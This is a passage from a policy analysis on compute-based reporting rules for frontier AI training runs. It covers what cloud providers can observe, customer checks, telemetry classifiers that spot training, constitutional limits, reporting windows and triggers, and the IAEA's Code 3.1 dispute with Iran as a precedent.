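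They expected few such customers. Because training runs differ so much in size, they thought most customers would either stay far below the threshold or order enough compute to cross it from the start. That was reasonable when only a handful of models were near the frontier, but it looks less safe now. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, about half of the models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 will be below 10^26. These forecasts count models rather than customers, and many of the models will come from the same few companies, but a threshold of 10^26 will probably still have plenty of developers just beneath it.

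A reporting rule can handle one large order delivered in stages more easily than a series of small orders. Anthropic's sixteen stages are part of a single commitment, so the supplier knew the full size before the first rack arrived. A rule that covers contracts would apply to that order from the start, as long as it counts all the compute promised and not just what has been delivered.

### A developer that already has the chips

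Compute requests are least informative when they come from the companies most likely to cross a high threshold. The table shows how long a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take three developers at 40% utilisation, based on Epoch AI's tentative estimates of the compute available to each at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Using the whole pool | Using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
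| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 1.7 days | 17 days |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 2.9 days or less | 29 days or less |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 4.1 to 4.8 days | 41 to 48 days |

No developer could use its whole pool for one run, because the chips are of several kinds, are in different places and are mostly needed for other work. A developer could more plausibly use a tenth. A tenth of Anthropic's pool was at least as large as the example cluster, and all three pools have probably grown a lot since then.

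A company that already controls the chips it needs for a training run doesn't have to request compute from anyone outside. Someone inside the company asks for chips, and the company reassigns them from another job. The time between request and use is however long the company needs to clear the chips and load the new work. Companies don't publish this figure. It is probably short when the chips already form one connected cluster, and longer when the company must first move customers elsewhere or improve the network.

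A company as large as Meta can redirect a lot of compute without buying more chips. Epoch AI cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users. Later that year Meta made frontier AI a priority, and Epoch AI thinks the balance may have shifted substantially. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, though not all were running yet. Ten percent of that total would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the size of the example cluster.

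Google has similar flexibility to reallocate compute. It has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using its own Gemini models. The other half goes to Google DeepMind, its frontier AI laboratory, and to other uses such as recommendation systems.

A developer that leases chips can start a new training run without placing a new order, much as an owner can, because the contract already covers the capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which may notice a change in the pattern of use. Anthropic's lease on its Google chips runs for five years, and Fluidstack's lease on the Lake Mariner buildings runs for ten, with options to extend.

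Egan and Heim saw part of this problem. They suggested that large technology companies might also have to monitor and record their internal use, and thought the government would probably need a new executive order to require it. Heim and colleagues go further and argue that a company should not be able to escape the rules by classing its use as internal. Both proposals would make the company act as its own provider, which would produce records but not the independent second account that makes a provider's report valuable.

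A rule could instead require a company to notify the government within a few days of approving an internal allocation of compute above the threshold. This would suit a company with its own pool better than any rule tied to a purchase. Large companies have to ration compute between teams, so they presumably record who asked for it, how much and for how long. The rule would need a second trigger for allocations that start small and grow, like the run that began with 20,000 chips. It would also rely on the company's honesty, since an approval for "general research" could cover almost anything.

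### What a provider cannot tell from an order

A large order gives the customer what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, the total number of operations the customer could perform. They point out that the customer can use it for one large training run, several small ones, or answering users' questions. A request for tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections makes a large run more likely but doesn't prove that one is planned.

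It is hard to tell from a data centre's hardware how a customer will use it, as Colossus 1 shows. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that SpaceX was moving its own training work from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, while Anthropic would use the compute it rented there mainly to serve Claude subscribers. An official who inferred a training run from the size of Anthropic's order would have been wrong about its main purpose, though Anthropic could still have used a third of the data centre for a training run.

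The number of models that an order will be used to train is just as uncertain. An order for 2×10^26 FLOP is twice the threshold in California's SB 53. If total use is two to four times the compute of the final run, as Egan and Heim suggest it can be, the final run would use between 5×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and might not exceed the threshold. The customer could also divide the compute among four unrelated models. A duty to report orders would therefore generate reports about runs that stay below the threshold.

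The provider also cannot know whether the plan will hold, and sometimes the developer cannot either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A company in that position may move chips from training to serving its paying customers, and move them back when new capacity arrives. Building plans also change. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that such changes can come after construction has begun.

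Either side can end the Colossus agreement with 90 days' notice, even though its payment schedule runs until 2029. In that time, the example cluster could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP. A customer that stays can change what it does with the chips without giving notice. A declaration of purpose could therefore be honest when the contract is signed but out of date within months, so a rule that relies on orders would also have to require the customer to correct the declaration when its plans change.

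## What compute providers can see and may pass on

A provider knows from the order how much compute a customer has bought. Once the customer starts work, the provider's systems also record how hard the chips are running and which machines are exchanging data. The provider can use these records to estimate how much compute the customer has used and make a good guess at whether the customer is training a model. It normally can't see what the model is, and American law may limit how closely a government can require it to look.

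### From the bill to the chip

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers and read providers' privacy policies to find out what they record. The table lists these records from least to most detailed.

| Record | What it shows about a training run | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who is paying and where the staff log in from | Yes, but the customer can falsify much of it |
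| Chip type and chip-hours | The most compute the run could have used | Yes, and the customer can hardly alter it |
| Requested configuration and duration | Whether all the chips could work on one model, and for how long | Yes |
| Network traffic and power draw | Which machines are working together, and when they are busy | Yes, for maintenance |
| Chip-level counters | Actual utilisation, and so a closer estimate of the compute used | Some providers |
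| Code, data and training settings | The model's size and design, and what it learned from | Normally no |

Suppose a customer rents the example cluster for 30 days. The bill shows 72 million chip-hours, enough for 2.6×10^26 FLOP at peak speed. The customer would have used 7.8×10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation or 1.3×10^26 at 50%, so the provider can't tell from the bill alone whether a run crossed 10^26. A smaller bill can rule that out, because 10,000 of the same chips couldn't reach 10^26 FLOP in 30 days even at peak speed.

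The requested configuration shows which machines can exchange data and so could take part in the same job. Traffic between the machines shows which are working together, and traffic in and out of the cluster can reveal whether machines elsewhere are also involved. Power draw rises when chips are busy, but not in proportion to the number of operations, so a provider using it to estimate operations would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

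Counters inside the chips give the best estimate of the compute used. They record how many instructions a chip has carried out and how busy its cores are, so the provider can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. The total is still an upper limit for any single run, because it may include failed runs and tests.

Without access to the code and data, the provider can't multiply parameters by tokens to check the developer's compute estimate. It also can't tell whether a model is being trained mainly on biological sequences, so it can't apply a separate threshold for such models.

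### Checking who the customer is

The know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 relies mostly on the coarse records. The government would set a threshold in total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models at the time. A provider would then have to check any customer whose use was going to cross the threshold.

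If a start-up ordered the example cluster, the provider would ask for its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also ask for the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each senior manager and each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these answers against government registers. It would ask in general terms what the compute was for and whether the start-up would rent any of it to others.

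Next, the provider would compare the start-up with a high-risk profile written by the government. Warning signs could include a sanctions listing, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models use. The provider would report a match to the government and refuse service where the law required it. It would record its decision either way.

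After the start-up got access, the provider would keep checking for larger orders and for use that didn't fit the stated purpose. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off a customer that reaches it before the checks are complete. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the example cluster would trigger the second warning on day 23, leaving about six days to finish the checks.

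Under this scheme, the provider reports risky customers rather than every large training run. A well-known American developer would pass the checks, and the provider would keep the details of its run on file. A government that wants to know about every run above the threshold would need to require providers to report each one, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in 2024. Heim and colleagues argue for checking domestic customers too, because a model developed at home can also be dangerous.

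### What banks learned about these checks

Egan and Heim modelled the scheme on American banking law. Banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury.

Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. Banks reported much more after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Their customers also tried harder to avoid the reports, for instance by splitting cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

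Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should show early that it will impose substantial fines for deliberate violations. They also suggest rewards for whistleblowers and spot checks on customers who may be hiding behind shell companies. Such a system can become expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a few providers and customers.

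Two differences weaken the comparison with banks. A bank knows exactly how much cash a customer has deposited, but a compute provider has to estimate how many operations a customer has performed. A compute provider may also depend heavily on one customer. SpaceX, for example, has more to lose by upsetting Anthropic, which rents one of its data centres, than a bank has by upsetting one depositor.

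### Telling training from other work

A provider can often recognise training from chip activity and network traffic, without reading any code. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange results in regular patterns and send little data outside the cluster. By contrast, chips that serve a chatbot are busier when demand is higher, and they constantly receive questions and send back answers.

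Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider first list the few configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would then run or simulate known jobs on them and record the power, traffic and chip readings. It would use these examples to set simple limits or train a classifier, which is software that learns to sort cases into categories. The provider would then ask large customers what they were doing, compare each answer with the classifier's result, and investigate if that result was uncertain.

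In early research, classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, Heim and colleagues point out that the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether telemetry, the readings a chip reports automatically, can distinguish training from everything else. That distinction matters more for a reporting rule. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Software can collect these once a second without measurably slowing the customer's work. A rival method that uses a debugging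 tool makes the work take at least 13 times as long.

Researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 used a finished model to answer questions, write text or recognise images. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. The runs were short, averaging about five minutes of chip time each.

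The classifier split the readings into 30-second stretches and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. It then classified each stretch using a random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not learned from. It recognised 98.9% of the training and mistook 3.1% of the other work for training.

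The changes over time are essential because a classifier that relied only on the ratio of calculation to data moved would mistake some other workloads for training. In a separate test on one type of chip, about a third of 286 non-training set-ups did as much calculation per unit of data moved as training does.

When Rahman and Tajdari disguised training as other work, the classifier still detected most of it, though its accuracy varied widely with the kind of disguise.

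An error rate of 3.1% can still produce many false alarms, because most jobs aren't large training runs. If a provider hosted ten large training runs and 1,000 other jobs, and the error rate held for whole jobs, it would get about 31 false alarms and ten correct ones. A provider could probably make fewer errors by combining readings over days or weeks, and by checking only customers with enough chips to cross the threshold. The classifier also outputs a probability, so a provider worried about accusing innocent customers could require a higher probability before acting.

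The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to frontier training. Rahman and Tajdari tested single machines with at most eight chips, while the example cluster would fill 12,500 such machines. The researchers expect larger runs to be easy to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much, which is plausible but untested. When the work wasn't disguised, the classifier was more than 99% accurate, even on chip models it hadn't seen before, but those all came from Nvidia, so Google's and Amazon's chips would need separate tests.

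Reinforcement learning may also be harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is similar to answering users. The study doesn't list reinforcement learning among its kinds of training. A provider might therefore detect pre-training reliably but miss part of the compute that the European Commission and California's SB 53 count.

### Contracts and encryption

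*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*) describes what the three largest cloud companies promise their customers. Amazon says it won't use customers' content without their consent and will disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft blocks its staff from accessing customer data by default and says it doesn't give any government its encryption keys. Google's terms are less explicit about access but commit the company to security measures that include encryption.

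The companies also offer confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable, even to the company running the machine, while a chip is working on it. Customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep their encryption keys to themselves.

Amazon's promise has an exception for legal duties, so it wouldn't prevent the company from obeying a reporting law. Encryption is a firmer barrier because a provider can't hand over data it can't read. But encryption does little to stop a provider from counting compute, since chip-hours, power use and network traffic remain visible. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers state in their terms of service which of these measurements they collect and how they store and use them.

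Confidential computing could eventually help a regulator too, because the protected part of a chip could confirm facts such as how much compute a run used or whether the developer carried out a safety test, without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated these methods in commercial use.

### What the US Constitution may forbid

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Courts have not settled whether it protects data that customers store in the cloud, so Lu reasons from cases about phones, email and online images of child abuse.

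A court would first have to decide whether the provider was acting for the government, since the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches for its own reasons. American law requires online platforms to report child abuse images they find but doesn't require them to look for them. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan users' files. Lu argues that, for the same reason, a provider wouldn't be a government agent if it only had to report training runs it already knew about. A duty to search for such runs would be legally riskier, especially if the provider had to examine content it now leaves alone.

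The court would also ask whether the customer could reasonably expect privacy. People generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied this principle to the numbers a caller had dialled, but distinguished them from the content of the call. Lu compares records of compute purchases and use to the dialled numbers, and thinks encrypted training data would remain protected. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, however, argues that encryption does not create a right to privacy, because the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected messages written in code or translated into another language.

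A provider might argue that customers consented to a search when they accepted its terms of service. Courts disagree about whether accepting the terms is enough. Lu doubts that accepting the current cloud contracts would be enough, because none includes a clear statement that the provider will monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

Chip-level readings are a harder case. They look more like dialled numbers because they don't reveal content and some providers already record them for business reasons. But a law requiring every provider to collect them and run a training detector would create a new kind of monitoring for the government's purposes. Appeals courts are divided over whether officials may open a file that software has flagged but no employee has examined. If a classifier flagged a training run, officials would therefore take less legal risk by asking the customer about it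 than by looking through the customer's data without a warrant.

The First Amendment limits what the government can make a company say. Courts usually uphold duties to disclose plain facts, and Lu expects the date of a training run and its compute to count as such facts. Under Commerce's 2024 proposal, the duty to report also depended on whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity. A provider would have to form an opinion about that, and courts might review such a duty more strictly.

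Lu thinks the government probably couldn't force providers to write software that breaks their own encryption. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to bypass an iPhone's security. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the question.

Lu proposes limiting reports to transaction records and objective measures of compute, and acknowledges that regulators would then learn less about how dangerous a model is. That loss matters little for a rule with a compute threshold, because the records needed to apply it are the ones a provider can most safely disclose.

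An American reporting duty could also conflict with privacy laws in foreign customers' countries. The EU's top court has twice struck down agreements on transferring data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

### Sharing information between competitors

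Egan and Heim want providers to share information about customers who may be splitting their work among several providers. But the providers are competitors, so American antitrust law may restrict what they can exchange. If they discussed their customers' orders and prices, for example, they could use the information to avoid competing for those customers.

Egan and Heim propose that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance on what providers may share, or that Congress protect such sharing by law. The two agencies set a precedent in computer security when they said that a well-designed system for sharing threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

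Providers could also limit what they reveal by using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Each would learn that a competitor serves some of the same customers, so they would probably still want official guidance.

### Developers that run their own data centres

A developer that trains on its own chips has every record in the table, including the code and data. It is not bound by a promise of secrecy to a customer, so no such promise stops it from sharing these records. But no separate company can confirm its figures.

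Heim and colleagues see a similar problem when a provider and a developer are close partners, as Microsoft and OpenAI were at the time of writing. Both companies profit from rapid progress in AI, which gives them an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. Heim and colleagues recommend more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they would require providers to be sufficiently independent of their customers, and could make a provider's licence or access to advanced chips depend on following the rules. They also suggest a register of chip sales, which would show who has enough chips for a large run but not how they use them.

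Officials could try to run a classifier in the developer's own data centre, but Rahman and Tajdari's method assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings. A cloud provider can be fairly confident of this because it controls the machines its customers use. A developer that owns the machines could send false readings, so a regulator would need chips that protect the readings from tampering and sign them cryptographically before they leave the site. It would also need a way to confirm that nobody had altered the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether anyone can build such hardware. Without it, a government has to rely mainly on the developer's own reports, backed by inspections and whistleblowers.

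## Reporting after the threshold and reporting before it

Reactive monitoring means counting the compute for a training run as a developer uses it and reporting the run once the total reaches the threshold. Predictive monitoring means reporting the run earlier, because a plan, an order or the size of a cluster suggests that it will reach the threshold. A count is better evidence, but on a fast cluster it may come too late for officials to do much before training ends. A forecast can come weeks before training starts, but some of the predicted runs will never take place.

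### Counting towards the threshold

A provider monitors a customer reactively by multiplying the chip-hours on the customer's bill by the operations a chip performs in an hour and keeping a running total. At 40% utilisation, an H100-class chip performs 1.44×10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes 69.4 million chip-hours. The example cluster uses 2.4 million chip-hours a day.

The table shows how much time Egan and Heim's alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold would leave before the example cluster crossed it.

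| Share of threshold | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Time left before 10^26 FLOP | Time left before 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.7 million | 14.5 days | 35 hours |
| 80% | 55.6 million | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 100% | 69.4 million | None | None |

At 100% of the threshold, the provider cuts off any customer it hasn't finished checking. Egan and Heim see this power as an advantage of cloud computing over exporting chips, since nobody can recall a chip that has left the country.

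An alert sent at a fixed share of the threshold gives less notice on a faster cluster. The notice is (1 − a) × C ÷ R, where a is the share, C the threshold and R the cluster's speed. With a million chips, the 80% alert would come only 14 hours before the run reached 10^26 FLOP. To give two weeks' notice of that threshold on the example cluster, the provider would have to send the alert at 52%. No alert could give two weeks' notice of 10^25 FLOP, because the cluster reaches that threshold in under three days.

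The result also depends on how the provider counts. If it assumes that every chip runs at peak speed, its total reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 12 instead of day 29. That gives officials an extra 17 days, but the provider also reports any customer whose true total reaches 4×10^25 FLOP.

The provider must also decide how far back to count. If the total never resets, a customer that uses 5,000 chips to run a chatbot will reach 10^26 FLOP after 19 months, even if it never trains a model. A rolling 18-month total would keep that customer just below the threshold and still cover the longest training run that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to accept.

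Monthly counting is too slow. If the provider checks the total only when it sends a bill, it could notice up to 30 days late that the total has passed the threshold. In that time, the example cluster would perform another 10^26 FLOP.

Even a prompt count measures a customer's account and not a model, so it includes experiments and the work of answering users' questions.

### How much compute a reporting window adds

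Suppose a rule gives the developer a fixed time to report after its run crosses the threshold. The most compute the run can add before the deadline is

G = R × W

where G is the gap in FLOP, R is the cluster's speed in FLOP/s and W is the reporting window in seconds. On the example cluster, a 14-day window adds 4.8×10^25 FLOP and a 90-day window adds 3.1×10^26. With a threshold of 10^26, the government could therefore first hear of the run at 1.5×10^26 FLOP or at 4.1×10^26. If nobody notices the crossing straight away, that delay lengthens W. If the run ends before the deadline, it adds less than G, but then the report comes after training has finished.

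The law fixes the window in days, while the gap grows in proportion to the number of chips.

| Chips at 40% utilisation | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Added in 14 days | Added in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 4.8×10^24 | 3.1×10^25 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 4.8×10^25 | 3.1×10^26 |
| 1 million | 2.9 days | 4.8×10^26 | 3.1×10^27 |

Two weeks is a reasonable deadline for the smallest of these clusters, which would add only 5% of the threshold in that time, but the largest would add almost five times the threshold.

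The gap also grows over the years. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps rising four- to five-fold a year and the runs stay the same length, clusters must speed up at the same rate. A law would have to shorten a 14-day window to about three days within a year to keep the gap constant. If the government raises the threshold as quickly as clusters speed up, the gap stays the same as a share of the threshold.

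The delay is less predictable with quarterly reporting. It ranges from one day, if a run crosses the threshold the day before a report is due, to about 90 days, if it crosses the day after. The average is about 45 days, in which the example cluster performs about 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

The obvious remedy is a shorter window, which need not burden the developer, who could send a one-line notice within a day and supply the details later. The example cluster would then add only 3.5×10^24 FLOP before the notice. Lowering the threshold also helps. At 10^25 FLOP with a 14-day window, the report would arrive by day 17, when the run had reached 5.8×10^25 FLOP. The government would receive many more reports, but it would learn of the largest runs before they passed 10^26 FLOP.

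Neither change can give notice before training starts. A run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP takes 35 days on the example cluster, so even a report filed the moment the run reaches 10^26 FLOP leaves less than six days before the model is complete.

### Plans, orders and clusters as triggers

The earliest trigger for reporting is a developer's plan to train a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier runs. As models become more dangerous, companies could also have to assess the risks before each run and eventually get permission for it. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring permission from the start. Before a developer trained any model above a compute threshold, the regulator would have to approve a document describing the model, the training timeline and the expected growth in the model's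 abilities. The regulator would then monitor the training against that document.

A simple notification needs only figures that the developer has already worked out for its own budget.

An order for compute can trigger a report from someone other than the developer. The provider, or the company that sells the chips, can calculate the most training compute that the order could deliver by a given date:

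C_max(T) = U × H × Σ nᵢ × (T − tᵢ)

Here U is the utilisation, H is the peak speed of one chip, nᵢ is the number of chips in a batch and tᵢ is the date when that batch starts work. The sum covers every batch that arrives before T, and the time from tᵢ to T is in seconds. For a single delivery, this is the ordinary hardware formula for training compute.

Suppose a customer orders 100,000 chips, delivered in four equal batches 30 days apart. The chips could perform at most 7.8×10^25 FLOP in the 60 days after the first delivery, but could reach 10^26 on day 69 and 1.6×10^26 on day 90. A rule that covers orders able to reach 10^26 FLOP within 90 days would apply to this customer from the day it signed the order, but a rule with a 60-day period would not.

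The length of that period determines how many orders the rule covers. At 40% utilisation, a customer needs about 96,000 chips to reach 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, 32,000 in 90 days and 7,900 in a year. A longer period therefore brings many more customers under the rule, most of whom will never train a model that large, but a shorter one misses developers who train for longer on smaller clusters.

The calculation should include chips the developer already controls. A developer with 90,000 connected chips might order only 10,000 more, which looks harmless on its own. The provider may not know about the other 90,000, so the developer has to be responsible for calculating the total.

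Controlling a cluster can also trigger a report, as it did under the American executive order of 2023. The formula is the same, except that every tᵢ is in the past and the chips stay available indefinitely. This trigger suits developers that own their chips and place no order before a new run. But the owner reports the cluster once and may then use it for years, so the report doesn't indicate when a run will start. Belfield proposes that the largest data centres also report their usage regularly.

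A customer's past use can also support a forecast, but all of these triggers work on the customer's first day, when there is no past use to study.

### How forecasts go wrong

Developers cancel, postpone or shrink runs, so a report based on a plan can describe a model that is never built, and officials may have spent weeks preparing to test it. The remedy is for the developer to file a short withdrawal notice. Officials should also treat the first report as provisional and start with preparation that takes little effort, such as finding out who is in charge of security.

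Reports based on orders or clusters have a larger problem, because the same chips can train a model or serve one to users. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the compute a widely used model uses to answer questions can eventually exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Suppose ten companies each control a cluster that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but only three do a training run that large. A rule based on capacity would produce ten reports, seven of them from companies that did no such run. Patterns of chip activity could help identify the three that did, but only once training has begun.

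Developers can also underestimate, sometimes honestly, how much compute a run will use. The European Commission accepts an error of 30%, so a developer that expects to use 7.7×10^25 FLOP could end up at 10^26. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 could therefore require advance notice of any plan above 7.7×10^25, which would cover every honest underestimate within that tolerance.

That margin does little when a plan changes during training, as with the earlier 100-day run that doubled to 40,000 chips on day 50, which pushed its total compute above 10^26 FLOP. If the developer must send an update within 14 days of approving the change, officials receive it by day 64, 33 days before the run crosses 10^26 FLOP. Without that duty, officials might not receive a report until day 111 under a reactive rule with the same window, after the run has ended.

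A duty to update doesn't help if a developer understates its plan on purpose, so officials need to compare the plan with actual use. Suppose the developer declares 9×10^25 FLOP, which takes 62.5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but the provider's records show 90 million. At the same utilisation, the unexplained 27.5 million chip-hours would supply another 4×10^25 FLOP, enough to take the run over 10^26. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as experiments or a utilisation of only 28%. Officials would have reason to ask about the mismatch and perhaps to request the training records, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied.

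The check is harder if a developer uses its own chips. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the work it is doing. Inspectors could later visit the data centre and compare what they find with the centre's usage reports. In 2023, Egan and Heim listed "proof of training" as a topic for research. It would let a customer confirm how it used its compute without revealing anything else to the provider.

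Duties that depend on intent are hard to enforce because officials have to show what a company decided and when. Belfield notes that a lot of planning and internal checks come before a frontier run, so there should be documents to show this. A rule is easier to apply if it names the acts that count as a decision, such as approving the budget, reserving the chips or signing a lease. The developer then has to report after the first of these acts, whatever it says it intends.

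### One run under both systems

Suppose the developer from the earlier example decides on 1 February 2027 to train a model that needs 1.2×10^26 FLOP. It signs a 90-day lease for the example cluster on 8 February. It gets the chips and starts training on 1 March, crosses 10^26 FLOP on 29 March and finishes on 4 April. The table applies a 14-day reporting window to each possible trigger, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

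| Trigger | Date of trigger | Report due | Timing against the end of training | FLOP used by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | 1 February | 15 February | 48 days before | None |
| Lease | 8 February | 22 February | 41 days before | None |
| Control of the cluster | 1 March | 15 March | 20 days before | 4.8×10^25 |
| Count reaches 10^26 | 29 March | 12 April | 8 days after | 1.2×10^26 |

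Officials who need four weeks to set up an evaluation could have it ready in time only if the decision or the lease triggered the report. If the provider forwarded its 50% alert to the government the same day, officials would hear about the run on 15 March, as early as they would from the report on the cluster.

Suppose the developer cancels the run on 20 February and uses the cluster to serve customers instead. The plan it reported on 15 February becomes a false alarm, which a withdrawal notice can correct within days. The lease and the cluster still trigger reports, because neither has changed. The provider's running total also still reaches 69.4 million chip-hours on 29 March if the chips are equally busy. Reactive monitoring avoids this false alarm only if someone counts training compute separately, and the developer is best placed to do so.

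Reporting a plan takes little work per run. Belfield (2024) expected only a few companies to carry out frontier runs, each once or twice a year. Updates add work, so the rule should require them only when the forecast crosses the threshold or changes by a set amount. To keep its count, a provider needs software that continuously monitors every large customer, although it already has most of the data. The capacity rule requires the fewest reports from each owner but the most work from officials, who have to find out what each cluster is being used for.

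Reactive monitoring provides much stronger proof. On 29 March the provider has records showing that the cluster performed about 10^26 FLOP, whereas on 15 February the government has only the developer's word. If the developer had not reported in February, officials would struggle to show that it broke the law until the count gave them a reason to ask for the developer's documents.

A government therefore learns more by requiring reports both before and after the threshold. The developer's plan should be the main report, since it comes first and is the only one that distinguishes training from other work. The government can use the provider's lease report to check whether the developer has left something out, and the provider's count to confirm afterwards what happened and find undeclared runs. For a developer with its own data centre, inspections would have to replace the lease report and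 the count.

### The nuclear inspectors' earlier deadline

In the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) changed when governments must supply the design of a new nuclear facility, replacing a deadline based on a fixed number of days with one based on a decision. The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons, and it needs the designs to plan its inspections. The rule, called Code 3.1, is part of the detailed arrangements that accompany each country's main safeguards agreement.

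The original version normally required the design no later than 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) explains that this gave the agency too little time to prepare. The new version requires the information as soon as the government decides to build the facility or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report on Iran, confirms both texts and adds that the government must send fuller information as the design develops, from the first definition of the project to the start of operation.

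*Certified Safe* describes how American drug regulation also gave officials more time. A 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days.

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it said it was returning to the 180-day version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the modified one. Acton replies that parliament hadn't ratified the original arrangements either, and that Iran regularly accepted other changes to them without a vote.

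The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran couldn't change the arrangements on its own and was acting inconsistently with them. It was more cautious about the main safeguards agreement, which requires designs "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. The agency had accepted the 180-day version as meeting that requirement for about 22 years, so it was hard to describe a return to that version as a breach of the agreement itself. The agency therefore had a weaker legal position under the agreement's vague duty to report early than under the precise rule in the arrangements.

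The dispute mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, near Qom. The modified rule required Iran to report the plant when it decided to build it, while the older rule let it wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due. The United States said that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran itself still accepted that the modified rule applied. Acton thought Iran was in breach either way, but wanted the agency to try to verify the American claim. A deadline that runs from a decision can lead to disputes about when the decision was made.

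Officials can sometimes settle that argument with public information. For a planned power plant at Darkhovin, the agency's lawyer relied on public statements by Iranian officials that the government had decided to build it. AI developers also announce leases and data centres, though they are less likely to announce a particular training run.

Iran also argued that because the older deadline applied, the agency had no reason to visit a reactor still at an early stage of construction. The lawyer answered that Code 3.1 governs when a country sends information, not when the agency may verify it. An AI law should likewise state the power to verify separately from the reporting deadline. Otherwise a developer could delay an inspection by disputing its reporting date.

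Updates can also cause disputes. The agency complained that Iran had substantially changed the design information for its Fordow enrichment plant without advance notice, which made inspections harder to adjust. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called that report incorrect, according to Crisis Group.

The modified rule has nonetheless become normal practice. Iran again stopped applying it in February 2021 and, according to the IAEA's June report, is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply it. The agency has therefore received no early designs for the new reactors Iran has announced. On 10 June, the agency's board repeated that the rule binds Iran, in a resolution with the same title as the report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The board adopted it by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

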